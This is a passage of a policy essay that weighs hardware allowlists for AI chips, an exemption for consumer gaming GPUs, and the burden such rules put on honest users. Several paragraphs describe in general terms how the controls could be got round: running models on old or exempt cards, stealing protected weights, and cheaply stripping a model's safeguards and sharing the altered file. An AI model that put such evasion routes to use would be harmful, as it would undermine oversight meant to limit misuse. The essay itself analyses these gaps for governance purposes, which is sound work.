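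Pooling home computers is also difficult because an organiser has to persuade, pay or deceive each owner, and an illegal project would attract fewer volunteers than an open one. Agora lets strangers join, but a central service run by Pluralis checks their hardware and software, assigns them work and can exclude them. A government could order a company to shut down such a service, though a covert group could run its own.

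Aarne and Petrie think it will probably never be feasible to use large numbers of home computers to train a model that is very powerful for its time. The training runs so far support that view, but they don't show the same for inference, where most machines can work alone.

### The case for exempting gaming cards

Aarne and Petrie give three reasons for exempting consumer GPUs: each misuser would have little computing power, anyone who hoarded cards would attract attention, and powerful weights would stay on protected chips.

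The claim about small amounts holds for each owner, even though desktop cards together have about a third of the computing power of datacenters.

Hoarding enough cards to match a large datacenter would be noticeable. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies and datacenter inspectors to find governments or big companies that try it, and suggest asking distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. They also suggest a small tax on consumer chips that can run any software or have fast networking. Most buyers might then choose something closer to a games console, which would be harder to misuse. These measures could work against a secret training cluster, but probably not against someone running inference, which takes a few dozen cards.

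The argument therefore relies mostly on keeping the weights of powerful models off unprotected hardware. Chips in a flexHEG system could refuse to send weights to any chip without the same protections.

That comes too late for weights already released, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, and it could work for future models only if their developers stopped publishing weights. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by months, so even if every closed model stayed secret, gaming cards would soon be able to run new open models with similar abilities. Closed weights might also be stolen, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that breaking into one protected device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

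They have two replies that don't depend on secrecy, the first being that people with more computing power should stay ahead. Better algorithms let a small computer do more, but they usually improve the largest models too, and defenders can use those models to prepare for what weaker ones will soon be able to do. An allowlist would then only have to govern the most capable models of the day, rather than stop anyone from getting a fixed level of ability.

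In cybersecurity this gives defenders a lead of perhaps six or seven months, the gap that Epoch AI measured in October 2026. They could use that time to find and fix flaws that an open-weight model will later be able to find. But a fix protects only those who install it, and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited the delay before fixes were installed. A better model for the defenders would not have helped much unless it also got the updates out faster.

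Aarne and Petrie's other reply is that police and intelligence agencies, helped by AI, would have to deal with any remaining harm. They accept that small amounts of computing power might prove a serious threat. They also doubt that any chip could recognise misuse, because the same search for software flaws can help someone repair a system or break into it. An approved model could therefore do harm on a compliant chip, so the police would be needed even if the allowlist had no gaps.

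### When a small amount is enough

The strength of these replies depends on how much a harm grows with computing power. Mass fraud or automated hacking of thousands of targets takes many agents, so reducing the hardware would reduce the damage. Other harms may need only one good answer, such as a working method for making a weapon, which one machine could produce.

Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computation that, as Gomes points out, rules based on training computation don't cover it. Someone who alters a model on one uncovered machine can then share the new file for use on every other uncovered machine.

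The Firefox attacks cost roughly $1,000 each. At 2026 prices, that would rent eight A100s for three to five days. Someone with one server not covered by an allowlist could therefore do a similar amount of work in about a week, without a cluster that inspectors or electricity data might reveal.

Cutting the remainder from 1% to 0.1% would therefore do little to reduce harms that need only one machine, unless it happened to remove the misusers' machines, but it could do more to reduce harms that depend on scale. Gomes likewise concludes that no single control deals with every threat, and would combine hardware checks with safety tests before release, incident reporting and legal liability. But liability mostly influences companies, which have money and reputations to lose, and has little effect on an anonymous person with a gaming card.

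### Who would bear the burden

A partial allowlist would restrict people who buy new chips and follow the rules, while someone determined to misuse a model could run it on an old or exempt chip. A university lab would need approval for each model it fine-tuned, and a small company might wait weeks to use a model that a criminal could run the same day on one of those chips.

Gomes argues that restrictions also push activity out of sight when people have no supervised alternative. In a 2025 Gartner survey that Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. With an allowlist, some people might move open-weight models from a cloud, where the provider can keep records, to a PC at home.

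Workplace bans are an imperfect comparison, because an employee can open a banned chatbot in seconds, while running a large model outside the allowlist takes suitable hardware. Someone who moves from a datacenter to one gaming card also has to accept a weaker model and far fewer agents. Gomes expects more people to stay within supervised channels if governments subsidise access to monitored clouds. Approving harmless models quickly would presumably have the same effect.

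Some countries would bear more of the burden than others. Gomes reports that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that 30 of those offer GPUs. Countries that can't train their own models often rely on adapting open-weight ones, so they would depend on whoever controlled the allowlist.

The objection about burdens is strongest when the aim is to stop every run, because the rule would inconvenience many honest users and still fail. It is weaker when the aim is to stop large-scale use, because a company that sells access to an unapproved model needs many chips and has to let customers find it, which makes it much easier for the authorities to find.
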